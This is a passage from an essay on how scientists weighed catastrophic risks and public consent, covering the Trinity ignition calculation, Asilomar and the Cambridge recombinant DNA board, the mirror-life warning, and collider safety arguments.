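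There are good reasons to doubt the figure. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, notes that many of Buck's quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and he wonders how much of the interview took place. Bethe also told Horgan that Compton never saw the calculations. LA-602 gives a ratio of energies, not a probability. The number has also changed in retelling, since Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The figure may reflect how much risk Compton thought he could bear, but it is poor evidence that anybody calculated the odds.

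In 1976, Bethe said that ignition is "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He was right about the air, but people deciding whether to go ahead also have to consider the chance that their physicists have made a mistake, which is called model uncertainty. Bethe had been less categorical soon after the war, when, Time reported, he told a Senate committee that igniting the air or the sea seemed "extremely unlikely".

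### The mistake at Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a fusion bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. The Los Alamos scientists expected only lithium-6 to contribute to the explosion, but fast neutrons split lithium-7 and produce more fusion fuel. Ord reports that the scientists predicted about five megatons, equivalent to five million tons of TNT, and got three times as much, with lithium-7 contributing more of the energy than lithium-6. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

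Ord thinks this should lower our confidence in the ignition calculation. The scientists had spent much longer on the Bravo calculation and knew more about fusion by then, yet they made a serious error. He argues that with humanity at stake, the chance of a major error should have been below 1%, and he doubts that the physicists of the 1940s can claim to have met that standard.

He is right about the calculators, but the two calculations had different aims. The Bravo scientists wanted their best estimate of the yield, so a missing reaction made the answer wrong. Those studying the atmosphere wanted an upper limit on the danger, and they exaggerated it wherever they were unsure. An error of a factor of three would have mattered at 10 MeV, where the safety factor was small, but not at the temperatures a real bomb could produce. An upper limit can still fail if everyone overlooks an important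 process, as the Bravo scientists did with lithium-7. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller did look for other reactions, including nitrogen with hydrogen from steam, and found none that changed the result.

### What secrecy could excuse

The case for keeping quiet was strong for most of the war. A public debate about whether an atomic bomb might ignite the air would have told Germany that the Americans thought they could build one. Even small physics results could have helped the Germans. Ord writes that the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite, a material that can be used in nuclear reactors. The Germans had measured it wrongly and relied instead on heavy water, whose supply the Allies could sabotage. Fermi's results might have corrected their mistake. If the choice was between informing the public and keeping Hitler from getting the bomb first, most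 people at the time would surely have preferred to stay uninformed.

By July 1945 the argument for secrecy was weaker, though it had not disappeared. Germany had surrendered, but Japan was still fighting, and the United States hoped to surprise it with the bomb. Spies had already given the Soviet Union detailed information about the project, which was still secret from American voters.

Some people in the project thought the government should reveal the bomb before using it. In June a committee at the Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent the government what became known as the Franck Report. It opposed a surprise attack on Japan and recommended demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. The committee wrote that the United States might then use the bomb against Japan if the United Nations and the American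 public approved. A panel that included Oppenheimer, Fermi and Compton reluctantly concluded that a harmless demonstration could not make Japan surrender.

Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition to President Truman dated 17 July, the day after Trinity. They asked him not to use atomic bombs unless Japan knew the detailed surrender terms and still refused them, and to weigh the danger of starting an arms race before deciding. Ord says that the petition never reached Truman and that General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, fired many of its signers.

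Both documents concerned how to use the bomb. Neither contained a request to postpone the test over the fear that it would ignite the atmosphere, and the demonstration that Franck's committee wanted would itself have been a nuclear explosion. But they show that some of the people who best understood the weapon thought the government could reveal it, even to the enemy, before the war ended. The Franck Report went further and made public approval a condition of using the bomb.

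The project could also have done more checking without breaking secrecy. Ord suggests that a separate team of atomic scientists could have studied the problem independently, while a "red team" looked for the strongest reasons not to proceed. Both groups could have worked under the same secrecy as everyone else. Later measurements at Oak Ridge were made even without directly telling every experimenter their purpose. Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, recalled that nobody had directly told him why the government wanted them.

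Telling a political leader would not have revealed any secrets either, although it might not have achieved much. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not promise him that a nuclear chain reaction would stop. Hitler disliked the idea of ruling over a glowing star, but he also joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire. Ball says that this concern was not why Germany failed to pursue the bomb seriously.

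On the whole, the physicists took reasonable care over the science. They raised the danger themselves, several of the best people in the field worked on it, and they chose assumptions that made the danger look greater. They fell short on independence, because everyone who checked the calculations belonged to the project to build the bomb. We can't know whether they would have stopped if the calculations had been less reassuring.

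The failure to inform the public is harder to excuse after the war ended in August 1945. In March 1946, before a series of tests that included an underwater explosion, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that he feared the water might ignite. He admitted he was no nuclear physicist, but he found the case for running "even the slightest risk" of such a catastrophe very weak. He also warned that the public might turn against science if it learned that the safety argument had been flimsy. His letter reached Groves, but it is unclear whether it changed anything. The government kept LA-602 classified until the 1970s, while it tested bombs hundreds of times more powerful than the Trinity bomb. According to *Experiment in Annihilation*, the wider public first got a real look at the fusion bomb programme because Castle Bravo went wrong.

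## Biologists who paused their own work: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Unlike the bomb physicists, who shared their fear only within the project, biologists who thought their experiments might start an epidemic published a warning in 1974. They also stopped some of their work with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined together from different organisms, until they could discuss the risks. Most of the harms they feared fell short of human extinction, so this is not strictly a case of existential risk. But nobody could retrieve a microbe once it had escaped and multiplied, and the people who might catch it had no say in whether scientists made it.

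### The pause of 1974

In the summer of 1971, during a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, graduate student Janet Mertz described an experiment planned by her group at Stanford University. The group, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, wanted to put DNA from a monkey virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus could cause cancer, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, worried that the altered bacteria might carry the virus's genes into people. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a magazine history of the affair, Berg was indignant but dropped the plan.

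Biologists like Berg knew a lot about genes but little about infection. Peterson (2010), in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, quotes the microbiologist Norton Zinder, who recalled that most of the early researchers had not learned how to protect themselves, let alone the public, from infection.

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made the technique much easier. Scientists began phoning Berg to ask for materials, often for what he called "some kind of horror experiment". When he asked, he found that they hadn't thought about the danger.

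In July 1974, a National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg published an open letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. In it, Berg, David Baltimore and nine colleagues asked scientists worldwide to put off two types of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early the next year.

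Cohen and Boyer both signed. The signatories admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen as a result.

The committee had no power to enforce the pause. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that everyone observed it anyway, although many scientists disliked it. It probably helped that the committee had named particular experiments and promised a meeting within months, so nobody was being asked to give up the field. The committee informed the public of the danger by publishing its letter in leading journals, but it addressed the letter to other scientists and did not ask anyone else for an opinion.

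### Three days of science and one evening of law

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. In their *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants, of whom 83 came from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the news media. The organisers invited scientists who were doing or considering such experiments, people chosen by the session chairs, and experts on the hazards. The invitees included four lawyers, one of them married to an organiser.

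*Science, Society, and the Expert Town Meeting* (1978), an eyewitness account by Roger Dworkin, another of the lawyers, describes three days of almost nothing but scientific talks, although the organisers had put ethical and legal concerns on the programme. Apart from one short talk, policy was left until the last evening. When somebody raised it earlier, the chair ignored the question or ruled it out of order. The participants did often say that they must avoid outside control.

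They also left out biological warfare, gene therapy, genetic screening and the environmental effects of modified crops. In 1975 the molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer complained that nobody at Asilomar had explicitly considered the broader social and ethical implications (quoted in Inf'OGM, 2025). Berg replied years later that those possibilities had still been far off, and that three days had barely been enough to address whether the planned experiments were safe. That is a fair defence of leaving out gene therapy, which did not affect whether a particular bacterium might escape. It is a weaker defence of leaving out weapons, because published techniques could also help an attacker. Peterson notes, however, that fear of biological warfare was easing as the superpowers negotiated bans.

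On the final evening, the lawyers spoke. Alexander Capron told the scientists that they were "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments", because society had to decide that. Dworkin told them that they might be personally liable if their work injured anyone. He writes that this would have been obvious to lawyers but shocked the scientists, and several of the people drafting the conference statement told him it had influenced them a great deal. The prospect of paying damages evidently made researchers more careful about accidents that people would survive and could sue over.

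The organisers wrote for most of the night and handed out a statement of about 2,500 words at 8:30 the next morning. Discussion started at nine and had to finish by noon. Participants voted by show of hands on amendments that Dworkin found almost impossible to write down. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, complained that the organisers were railroading the group, but the participants adopted the statement by an overwhelming majority.

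### The containment rules

The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) proposed that most of the research should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. It set out four levels of containment, for minimal, low, moderate and high risk. The lowest required ordinary good practice, such as not eating in the laboratory, while the highest required airlocks, showers and treatment of the outgoing air. For the more dangerous work, scientists would also have to use organisms that survived poorly outside the laboratory, so that safety did not depend entirely on walls and filters. A few experiments still had to wait because they seemed too dangerous even with the strictest precautions available.

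The organisers admitted how little they knew. Hardly anyone had studied how laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, and molecular biologists did not usually do that kind of research. The organisers therefore proposed starting with strict rules and adjusting them as evidence came in. This allows most mistakes to be corrected, which is an advantage over a single yes-or-no decision, but it assumes that an early mistake will be small enough to survive.

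The statement also made the head of each laboratory responsible for telling staff about the hazards before an experiment began and discussing them freely, but it included no similar duty to people living near the laboratory.

The NIH adopted interim rules based on the statement the day after the meeting, and published full guidelines on 23 June 1976.

### Too little outside control, or too much fear

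Science for the People, an organisation of politically radical scientists, boycotted Asilomar. Its genetics group sent an open letter that accused the "molecular biology community" of usurping the decision and demanded that the public take part directly. Botelho (2019) notes in *The Insights of Radical Science in the CRISPR Gene-Editing Era* that scholars who study science have also long considered the conference insular.

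Dworkin compares Asilomar to a 17th- or 18th-century New England town meeting, where the leaders proposed and everybody else ratified. The participants ate together, shared rooms and needed to get back to work, so they were under strong pressure to agree. But he defends the organisers' motives. They had halted their own research, invited their opponents and let reporters watch, and he doubts that any of the organisers benefited from it.

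His defence answers the charge of bad faith, but the scientists still had a conflict of interest. Berg writes that the participants had a stake in moving the science forward and in not leaving others to set the rules. Some soon had money at stake too. Boyer co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and its shares doubled in value as soon as they began trading in 1980. As at Los Alamos, the people who assessed the danger wanted the work to continue, but this time journalists could report on how they assessed it.

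James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, had the opposite complaint. He had signed the 1974 letter but soon called himself a "jackass" for it, and by 1977 he thought the whole affair "hopelessly overblown". Berg also changed his mind about the danger. In February 1978 he drafted, but never published, a revision of his letter pointing out that more than 250 studies had given no indication of harm. The NIH loosened its rules that year and again in 1980, and made them voluntary in 1981. In 2004 Berg wrote that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without incident, and that those who had seen no risk at all were right.

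Some of the early experiments took place under the rules, so their safety does not prove that careless work in 1974 would have been harmless. But the later safety record is so long that the original fear now looks misplaced. That does not make the pause a mistake, because the signatories had almost no data and asked for a delay that lasted seven months. Watson's complaint is stronger when applied to the political response that followed. Politicians had introduced 16 bills in Congress by 1978, and Berg spent years travelling to hearings to defend research he had been the first to question. Baltimore later thought things would have been "a lot worse" if the scientists had kept quiet.

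### Cambridge appoints a citizens' board

Harvard University wanted to build a P3 laboratory, the second-highest of four containment levels, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, enjoyed fighting with Harvard and suggested to reporters that its scientists might make an incurable disease or a monster. The city council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July 1976, and more people came than the room could hold. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments at the two highest levels. The council also voted to create a Cambridge Experimentation Review Board.

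James Sullivan, the city manager, had to choose the members. In a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976), he explained why he had rejected two obvious designs. He expected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens to become a contest for the neutral votes. He decided against a panel of scientists because the scientists were the ones disagreeing, and he doubted he could find any who had not already made up their minds.

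He instead appointed nine residents, none of whom did biological research. The health commissioner was the first chairman. The others were an infectious disease physician, a public health nurse, a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a businessman who had once been mayor, a former city councillor, a member of a neighbourhood citizens' committee and a scholar of urban development.

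Sullivan asked them whether research at the P3 level might harm public health in the city, but nobody asked them to decide whether the research was worth doing. They could hire scientific consultants, demand reports from the safety committees at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), inspect laboratory plans and take questions from residents.

The Harvard Crimson, Harvard's student newspaper, reported at the time that the members had two months for their inquiry. According to Cambridge Day, which counts seven members, they met twice a week for four months and heard arguments from both sides, as a jury would. They toured laboratories at Harvard and MIT and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate who opposed the research. According to the Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, they heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated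 for another 25 hours.

The board concluded unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. The members wanted every institution to write a safety manual, train its staff, and include at least one outsider on its safety committee to represent the community. They also asked for weaker strains of bacteria in P3 experiments, tests of whether the resulting organisms resisted common antibiotics, and checks on whether any survived in laboratory workers.

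The council voted on 7 February 1977. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci's proposal to ban the research completely failed, and that he then voted with everyone else for the board's proposals, which passed 9–0. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) made the NIH guidelines and the extra conditions binding on everyone working with recombinant DNA in the city. It banned experiments in the most dangerous class. A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review research proposals and visit laboratories, and would have to approve any later relaxation of the NIH rules for an experiment.

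Anyone who broke the ordinance faced a fine of $200 a day. A full year of violations would have cost Harvard $73,000, a small sum for the university, but the health commissioner could also close the laboratory. In 1981 the council extended the law to large-scale commercial work. The City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022) shows that the committee still exists under a slightly different name.

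### Can ordinary people judge a technical risk?

The usual objection to consulting the public is that most people cannot follow the science. Someone who can't check a claim about bacterial genetics has to decide whom to believe, and may believe whoever sounds most confident or most frightening. Cambridge seemed a likely place for this to happen, since its mayor was talking about Dr Frankenstein. If the objection were right, the board would probably have panicked and banned the research, or approved it without understanding it.

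Wald and the biochemist Matthew Meselson disagreed about recombinant DNA, but The Harvard Crimson reports that the board's work impressed both of them. Wald said that the members had educated themselves very successfully and shown "sober judgement". Because the board had decided against him, his praise is better evidence that it did its work well than praise from the winning side.

It is harder to rule out that the members simply deferred to the experts. Cambridge Day says that the supporters of the research had the more polished argument and that the existing data favoured them, so the verdict alone doesn't show whether polish or evidence persuaded the board. But the board's extra conditions suggest that its members understood where the danger lay. If the fear was that the bacteria might colonise people and spread resistance to antibiotics, it made sense to test the bacteria for resistance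 and look for them in the staff.

The council's votes also suggest that studying the issue reduced alarm. The council split 5–4 after two crowded hearings but voted unanimously after the board's report. The following year, three of the board's members advised the new Biohazards Committee, Dahl (1977) reported in *DNA Panel Hears Advice, Ponders Goals*.

None of this shows that a national electorate could do the same. Sullivan had picked people who were active in city life, some with medical training, and they each put in about 100 hours. Most voters will never spend that long on any political question. The board is therefore only one example, and it is better evidence for small citizens' panels than for referendums.

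The objection also assumes that the experts were competent to decide. They understood the genetics, but Zinder's recollection and their own conference statement show that many of them knew little about infection or about bacteria in the wild. Capron told the scientists themselves that their group was not competent.

Cambridge went further than consultation, because its elected council could have refused the research. By adopting the ordinance, the council gave something close to collective consent on behalf of the city's residents, but it could not consent for anyone else. Vellucci told the first hearing that everyone could be affected wherever the work took place. A dangerous bacterium would not have stopped at the city boundary, and Harvard's scientists could have moved a forbidden experiment to another town.

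### Asilomar fifty years later

In February 2025 the historian Luis Campos and the biologist Drew Endy invited people back to Asilomar for a summit called "The Spirit of Asilomar". According to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, 300 people from six continents attended. The organisers included early-career researchers and indigenous organisations. According to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), the participants split into five groups, which covered research on pathogens and weapons, AI and biotechnology, synthetic cells and mirror life, organisms used outside conventional containment, and the future of the field. The 1975 organisers had set aside several of these topics.

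The summit ended with 27 published recommendations, called "entreaties", rather than one set of rules. Rice University archived them as a reference for scholars, policymakers and the public. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* explains that at least 30 participants had to sign an entreaty before it could be published. Since 300 people were present, a tenth of them could publish one, so the entreaties don't show that the meeting as a whole agreed on anything. The participants of 1975 reached near-unanimity and changed federal policy within a day, but they were a much narrower group discussing a much narrower question.

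### A warning about mirror life

Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves. All known life builds DNA from "right-handed" components and proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Evolution can't produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and would have to reverse all these molecules at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

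In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria. For some of them, creating such bacteria had been a long-term goal. In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) say that most of them were initially sceptical about the danger.

They fear that the natural defences against bacteria would fail. Immune systems recognise many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and a mirror bacterium's molecules would have the wrong shapes. If it entered the body through a small wound, it might multiply unchecked and kill. The viruses that normally infect bacteria could not infect it, and many of the creatures that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it. It might then spread through soil and water like an invasive species with few predators. The scientists cannot rule out a worst case in which it causes lethal infections in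 a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

Many things could prevent this. For instance, a mirror bacterium might find less food that it could use. The authors call their analysis "necessarily uncertain", but they think that even a mirror bacterium able to invade only some environments could do unprecedented and irreversible harm. Medicines or resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across the whole planet.

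Adamala and colleagues also reject containment, the solution that Asilomar relied on. A mirror bacterium could escape from a secure laboratory by accident. If scientists made it depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, it could evolve to live without that nutrient. Somebody could also remove the safeguards deliberately. The organisers at Asilomar asked how well to contain each recombinant DNA experiment, but Adamala and colleagues argue that the irreversible step is making the first mirror bacterium, because that would show others how to do it.

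They recommend that nobody be allowed to try to create mirror bacteria, and that funders announce they won't fund such work. They would also block production of certain key components. They would still allow most research on synthetic cells and on individual mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs. They see little benefit in whole mirror bacteria, because chemists can make the useful molecules in other ways.

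### How early is too early?

Adamala and colleagues say that making a mirror bacterium is probably at least a decade away and would need large investments. Two of them, writing in Think Global Health, give a range of 10 to 30 years. Estimates in *The story of mirror life* (2025) run from 10 to 50 years, and Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who signed the warning, says there that it is probably "quite some ways" off.

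The best reason for calling restrictions premature is that no one can test a mirror bacterium that does not exist, so the case against it rests on theory and on experiments with separate molecules. Distinguished biologists were also worried about recombinant DNA in 1974, and they were wrong. Restrictions written decades too early might be poorly targeted, and officials who don't understand the difference between mirror bacteria and mirror molecules might discourage the drug research that the authors want to protect.

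The comparison with 1974 also shows why an early warning is useful. By the time Berg's committee wrote its letter, laboratories around the world had experiments planned, and every month of delay held up somebody's results. Stopping is much easier when no laboratory is near its goal and few careers depend on reaching it. Biologists also learned, largely by working with recombinant DNA, that it was safe. Doing the same with mirror bacteria would mean creating the organisms that biologists are now warning about. But those biologists point out that scientists can study how immune systems react to mirror molecules without building an organism, so the fear is at least partly testable. It seems reasonable to hold off on making the bacteria while letting the surrounding research continue, provided that somebody keeps looking for evidence that the fear is wrong.

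The 38 scientists asked for a much wider discussion than the organisers of Asilomar did in 1975. They invited researchers, governments, funders, industry, civil society and the public to join, and released a long technical report that critics could check. They planned meetings for 2025, and *Planetary Protection & Biosafety*, a notice about the technical report, lists the National University of Singapore among the places involved. They invited the public only after reaching their own view, though they described their recommendations as a starting point. People also have at least a decade to object, compared with three hours on the last morning at Asilomar.

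Their recommendations, like the 1974 letter, are not binding. Berg's committee could rely on a small field whose members knew one another and depended on a few funders. Making a mirror bacterium is expensive, which gives funders similar power for now, but they will lose it if the technology becomes cheap, so the mirror-life scientists also want laws. They would drop their objection if "compelling evidence" showed that mirror life was not extraordinarily dangerous, but they do not say who should judge that evidence. In Cambridge, nine residents and an elected council made that kind of judgment about recombinant DNA, but no council represents everyone a mirror bacterium might infect.

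## Particle colliders and the objection that the probability is tiny

The scientists who warned about mirror life think the danger could be large. Physicists have mostly thought the danger is very small for particle colliders, which accelerate particles almost to the speed of light and smash them together. In 1999 and again in 2008, some people feared that a new collider would destroy the Earth. The physicists who answered them were very probably right that it would not, so colliders are a good test of the claim that a small enough probability creates no duty.

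### Two scares

Brookhaven National Laboratory built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) to smash gold nuclei together. In 1999, shortly before it started up, a reader wrote to *Scientific American* to ask about black holes. According to *The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it was not credible that RHIC would make any. But he also mentioned a "speculative but quite respectable possibility" that it would make strangelets, which are lumps of a new kind of matter, though he thought a strangelet disaster was "not plausible". The *Sunday Times* soon ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

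Brookhaven asked four physicists, including Jaffe, Busza and Wilczek, to review the danger. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* found no reason to delay the collider, which began operating in 2000.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, then built the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which collides protons at much higher energies. A panel of independent experts declared it safe in 2003, and in 2008 CERN's managers commissioned an update. The update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), again found no danger. Four of its five authors worked at CERN. A few opponents went to court but stopped neither machine.

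### Strangelets, vacuum decay and black holes

Ordinary nuclei contain two types of quark, called up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third, heavier type, and some theorists think it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A small lump of strange matter is called a strangelet. If a strangelet had a negative charge, it would attract and absorb nuclei, which are positive, and might keep growing until it had converted the whole planet. Jaffe and colleagues wrote that this could happen only if strange matter was stable, small lumps of it lasted long enough, the lumps were negatively charged, and a collision could make one. They considered each of these unlikely. The collisions are so hot that physicists have compared making a strangelet in one to making an ice cube in a furnace.

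Vacuum decay would be even worse. Empty space might not be in its lowest possible energy state. If a violent collision pushed one spot into a lower state, the change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

According to Einstein's theory, gravity between two colliding particles is far too weak to make a black hole. But if space has extra dimensions that are too small to notice, gravity might be much stronger over very short distances. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) points out that advances in string theory undermined the assumptions behind Wilczek's confident answer of 1999. By 2008 physicists could no longer rule out that a collider could make black holes. They relied instead on Stephen Hawking's theory that tiny black holes evaporate almost at once. Most physicists accept the theory, but nobody has observed the radiation it predicts. A black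 hole that failed to evaporate might sink into the Earth and slowly swallow it.

### The evidence from cosmic rays and dead stars

The main safety argument is that similar collisions already happen in nature without causing a catastrophe. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, constantly hit the Earth, the Moon and the stars, many of them with more energy than any collider can produce. Ellis and colleagues calculated that cosmic rays have produced the equivalent of the LHC's entire planned programme about 100,000 times on the Earth alone, and the Earth has survived. The margin is even larger for vacuum decay, since Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10<sup>47</sup> comparable collisions have taken place in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, compared with 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> planned at RHIC.

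However, a cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever the collision creates keeps moving at enormous speed. A new black hole could fly straight through the Earth. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and their motions largely cancel out, so a black hole might be slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. The Earth's survival of cosmic ray collisions is therefore weaker evidence that colliders are safe than it seems.

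Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, repaired the argument. An electrically charged black hole would stop inside the Earth even if a cosmic ray had made it, so the Earth's survival is good evidence that charged ones are harmless. Giddings and Mangano therefore studied stable, uncharged black holes, although they doubted that any consistent physics would allow them.

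How fast such a black hole grew would depend on the distance over which the extra dimensions strengthened gravity. If that distance was less than about 200 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), the Sun would die before the black hole could consume the Earth. If it was more than about 15 ångströms, cosmic rays would have made the same black holes in white dwarfs, the remains of dead stars. White dwarfs are dense enough to stop even a fast, uncharged black hole, which would then have destroyed the star in far less than a billion years. Astronomers can see white dwarfs older than that. The two ranges overlap, so together they cover every possible distance. Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide another check.

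Giddings and Mangano also chose pessimistic assumptions throughout, with black holes growing as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars. Their paper is impressive, but it is not an independent check on CERN, because Mangano worked there and wrote the 2008 review with four others, and that review relied on the paper.

### Kent turns the bounds into deaths

For strangelets, the physicists calculated how large the risk could be without contradicting what astronomers observe. Jaffe and colleagues used the survival of the Moon. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, 1999) used the fact that few stars explode. If cosmic rays made dangerous strangelets in space, some would end up inside newly forming stars and blow them up. These calculations give upper bounds, and the true risk might be zero.

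In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Adrian Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, multiplied the bounds by the six billion people then alive. The table gives the results for RHIC's planned ten years of operation.

| Calculation | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Jaffe and colleagues, most favourable assumptions | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
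| Dar and colleagues, main result | 2 in 100 million | 120 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, intermediate assumptions | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Jaffe and colleagues, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Kent argued that no government would approve RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. He said that, by the usual principles of risk analysis, a gamble with 120 expected deaths is at least as bad as 120 certain ones. So the bound from Dar and colleagues could not by itself show that the collider was safe enough. Alvaro de Rujula, one of Dar's co-authors, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population.

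Kent also found plain mistakes. Dar and colleagues had written that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, but their bound of 2 in a billion per year allowed for one expected destruction of the Earth over that time. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues had described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, they tightened the bound tenfold and removed the reassurance. In the revised version, they say that they do not try to decide what risk is acceptable, and that they rely mainly on theoretical reasons for thinking dangerous strangelets impossible. Kent thought this position might be defensible, but Brookhaven had presented a different case to the public.

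To find an acceptable limit, Kent looked at British rules for nuclear waste. These require operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the people most exposed until it is below one in a million per year. Kent assumed a typical accident would kill about five people. An accident that killed everyone would be about a billion times worse, so he concluded that its probability should be far below one in 10<sup>15</sup> per year. When he also counted future generations, he suggested a limit of one in 10<sup>22</sup>.

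Those limits are extremely strict. A risk of one in 10<sup>15</sup> per year would mean about one expected death every 170,000 years in a world of six billion people. Kent's comparison also treats the waste rule as a limit on total deaths, but the rule limits the risk to each exposed person. RHIC easily meets that standard, because even the bound from Dar and colleagues gives each person a yearly risk 500 times smaller than one in a million. This is again the choice between individual risk and expected deaths, which physicists have no special authority to make.

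Kent's complaint about procedure is harder to answer. He wrote that theoretical physicists and administrators had set RHIC's safety standard without involving representatives of the public or professional risk analysts. He wanted people to agree on acceptable limits on risk long before any particular experiment, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the result.

### Why our survival is weak evidence

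Arguments from survival have another flaw. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that observers can live only on planets that have not been destroyed. Suppose vacuum decay wiped out a typical region of space every 10,000 years. A few regions would escape for billions of years by luck, and anyone able to consider the question would live in one of them and look back on a long, safe history, as we do. RHIC had been running for five years before anyone closed this gap in its safety argument.

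The remedy is to look at objects whose destruction we would survive. If another planet had collapsed into a black hole, its gravity would still pull on its neighbours and astronomers would have noticed. Giddings and Mangano's white dwarfs also qualify, since a distant star could vanish without harming us.

Vacuum decay is harder to rule out, because it would arrive at the speed of light, without warning. Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation instead, about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If decay were common, most surviving observers should find themselves on planets that formed earlier, because few regions would last long enough to form later ones. They concluded that natural disasters of this type happen to a given planet at most about once in a billion years. They assumed natural collisions were at least a thousand times more likely than colliders to cause one,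 so they put the risk from colliders below one in 10<sup>12</sup> per year.

Kent, in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, objected that strangelets and black holes cannot destroy a planet before it exists, so we can learn nothing about them from the date it formed. In a revised version, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked him for spotting loopholes and relied on the date only for vacuum decay. Kent also disputed their description of a risk of one in 10<sup>12</sup> a year as "reassuringly small". Among six billion people, that risk means only 0.006 expected deaths a year. But Kent had estimated that 10<sup>17</sup> people might live in the future, and if they count equally, the expected loss is 100,000 lives a year.

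### What if the safety argument is wrong?

No published calculation gives the odds that an LHC black hole will destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, speaking at a conference in Oxford, put them below one in 10<sup>40</sup>. Nobody needs to worry about a risk that small, but people make mistakes far more often than once in 10<sup>40</sup> attempts.

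Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to include this possibility. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. The catastrophe can happen in two ways, with the argument sound or with it unsound, so its total probability is the sum of the two:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A).

The probability that two things both happen is the probability of one multiplied by the probability of the other given the first. That gives:

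P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The vertical bar means "given that". A safety report supplies only P(X | A), the chance of disaster if its reasoning is right. Suppose that chance is one in a billion, the chance that the reasoning is wrong is one in a thousand, and the chance of disaster in that case is also one in a thousand:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001001.

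The total probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's own figure of one in a billion. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total. With eight billion people alive, expected deaths rise from 8 to about 8,000.

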